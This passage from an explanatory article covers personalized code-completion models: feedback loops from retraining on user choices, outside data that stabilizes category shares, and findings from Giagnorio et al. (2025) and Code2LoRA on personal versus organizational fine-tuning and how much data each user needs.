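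The two-form example needs much less outside data. The starting point stops mattering once more than half of the data come from an outside source with equal numbers of both forms. With 20% outside data, the starting point still determines whether a given form settles at 89% or 11%. In the experiments, the share of planes leveled off at around 50% when half of the data came from outside. In the text experiments, GPT-2 didn't reproduce an even mix of categories even when all of its training data came from an outside source with an even mix, and the shares fluctuated from round to round.

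The choice of outside data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues assigned each image class a cost and looked for the cheapest outside data that would keep four expensive classes at 8% or more. Almost all of the outside data their method selected was from those four classes. After 20 rounds the classes had 8.4% to 11.3% each, although two-thirds of the training data came from the user's choices. An even mix also met the target when it made up 80% of the training data, but cost about one and a half times as much. When it made up only half, it cost slightly less than the tailored mix but missed the target.

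A company could use the same method to keep a private assistant from dropping a useful library that its user rarely chooses. But the single stable point depends on the outside data, so whoever selects those data would influence every user's private model.

### What personalized completion has achieved

The best evidence on personal code models comes from Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*. They used the change histories of 136 Java developers at two open-source organizations, 100 at Apache and 36 at Spring. For each developer, they set aside the 500 most recent completion tasks for testing. They then fine-tuned two copies of a small generic model with 60 million parameters, one on the developer's own earlier code and the other on the code of all the selected developers in her organization up to the same date.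 They counted how often each model's completion exactly matched what she had written.

| Training data | Developers with better completions | Statistically significant | Typical (median) gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, developer's own code | 76 of 100 | 33 | 2.0 points |
| Apache, organization's code | 93 of 100 | 70 | 4.0 points |
| Spring, developer's own code | 30 of 36 | 8 | 1.2 points |
| Spring, organization's code | 35 of 36 | 17 | 2.4 points |

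Personal training helped most developers a little and a few a great deal. One Apache developer's score rose by 42 points. Giagnorio and colleagues found that the largest gains went to developers who wrote a lot of project-specific boilerplate. Their personal models had learned which functions a project used, so the gains don't show that the models had learned anyone's style. Three developers got significantly worse completions, partly because their models repeated suggestions or added unnecessary code.

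The organization's model did better mainly because it had far more data. For the ten most prolific developers in each organization, Giagnorio and colleagues also trained a model on a random sample of the organization's code, equal in size to the developer's own training set. The personal model did better in all five comparisons where the difference was significant, so an example from the user is more useful for training than one from a colleague.

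The same held for Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model tested on the same 20 developers. From a baseline of about 46%, personal training raised the share of exact matches by an average of 2.8 percentage points and organizational training by 3.8 (averages calculated from the study's results). To save computation, the researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small add-on with 40 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, adapters for a million users would need about 80 terabytes, so storage needn't rule out personal models.

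### How much data a user needs

Giagnorio and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per developer, and the developers in the study had between 1,000 and 46,600. At Spring, only 36 of the 818 leading contributors they examined met the requirement. The 13 developers in the study with about 2,000 examples or fewer gained an average of 0.7 points from personal training, compared with 1.6 points for the 10 with more than 10,000 (again calculated from their results). Organizational training gave the first group 2.1 points, so a personal model helped these developers less than the organization's did.

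These examples came only from new lines in finished production code, so an editor would collect examples faster. A user who sees 100 suggestions a day could supply 1,000 examples in two weeks. But with a pull of 0.8, most of the text in those examples would repeat what the model had suggested.

*Code2LoRA* (2026) found a similar problem with training a separate adapter for each code repository. These adapters did worse than the unadapted model on 41 of 389 repositories, mostly those with little training data. The paper's alternative is a second network, trained on 409 repositories with an average of about 97 examples each, that generates an adapter for each repository. The generated adapters did worse than the unadapted model on fewer than 2% of repositories. This is another form of partial sharing, since what the network learned from other projects affects every adapter it generates.

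Jiang and colleagues recommend sharing one model and personalizing only the filter that decides what each user sees, which takes fewer resources. But a filter can only withhold suggestions. In the running example, if a novice's filter hid every one-liner from the shared model, she would see loops in a fifth of the places and no suggestions in the rest.

None of these studies retrained a personal model on text that the user had written with that model's help. Giagnorio and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, on project histories, some of which go back more than 20 years. Much of that code probably predates AI assistants, so it would reflect developers' own practice far better than a live log does. A company may therefore see smaller gains than they did when it first retrains on a live log. With a pull of 0.98, that first retraining would move the model only 2% of the way toward the user's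 own practice.
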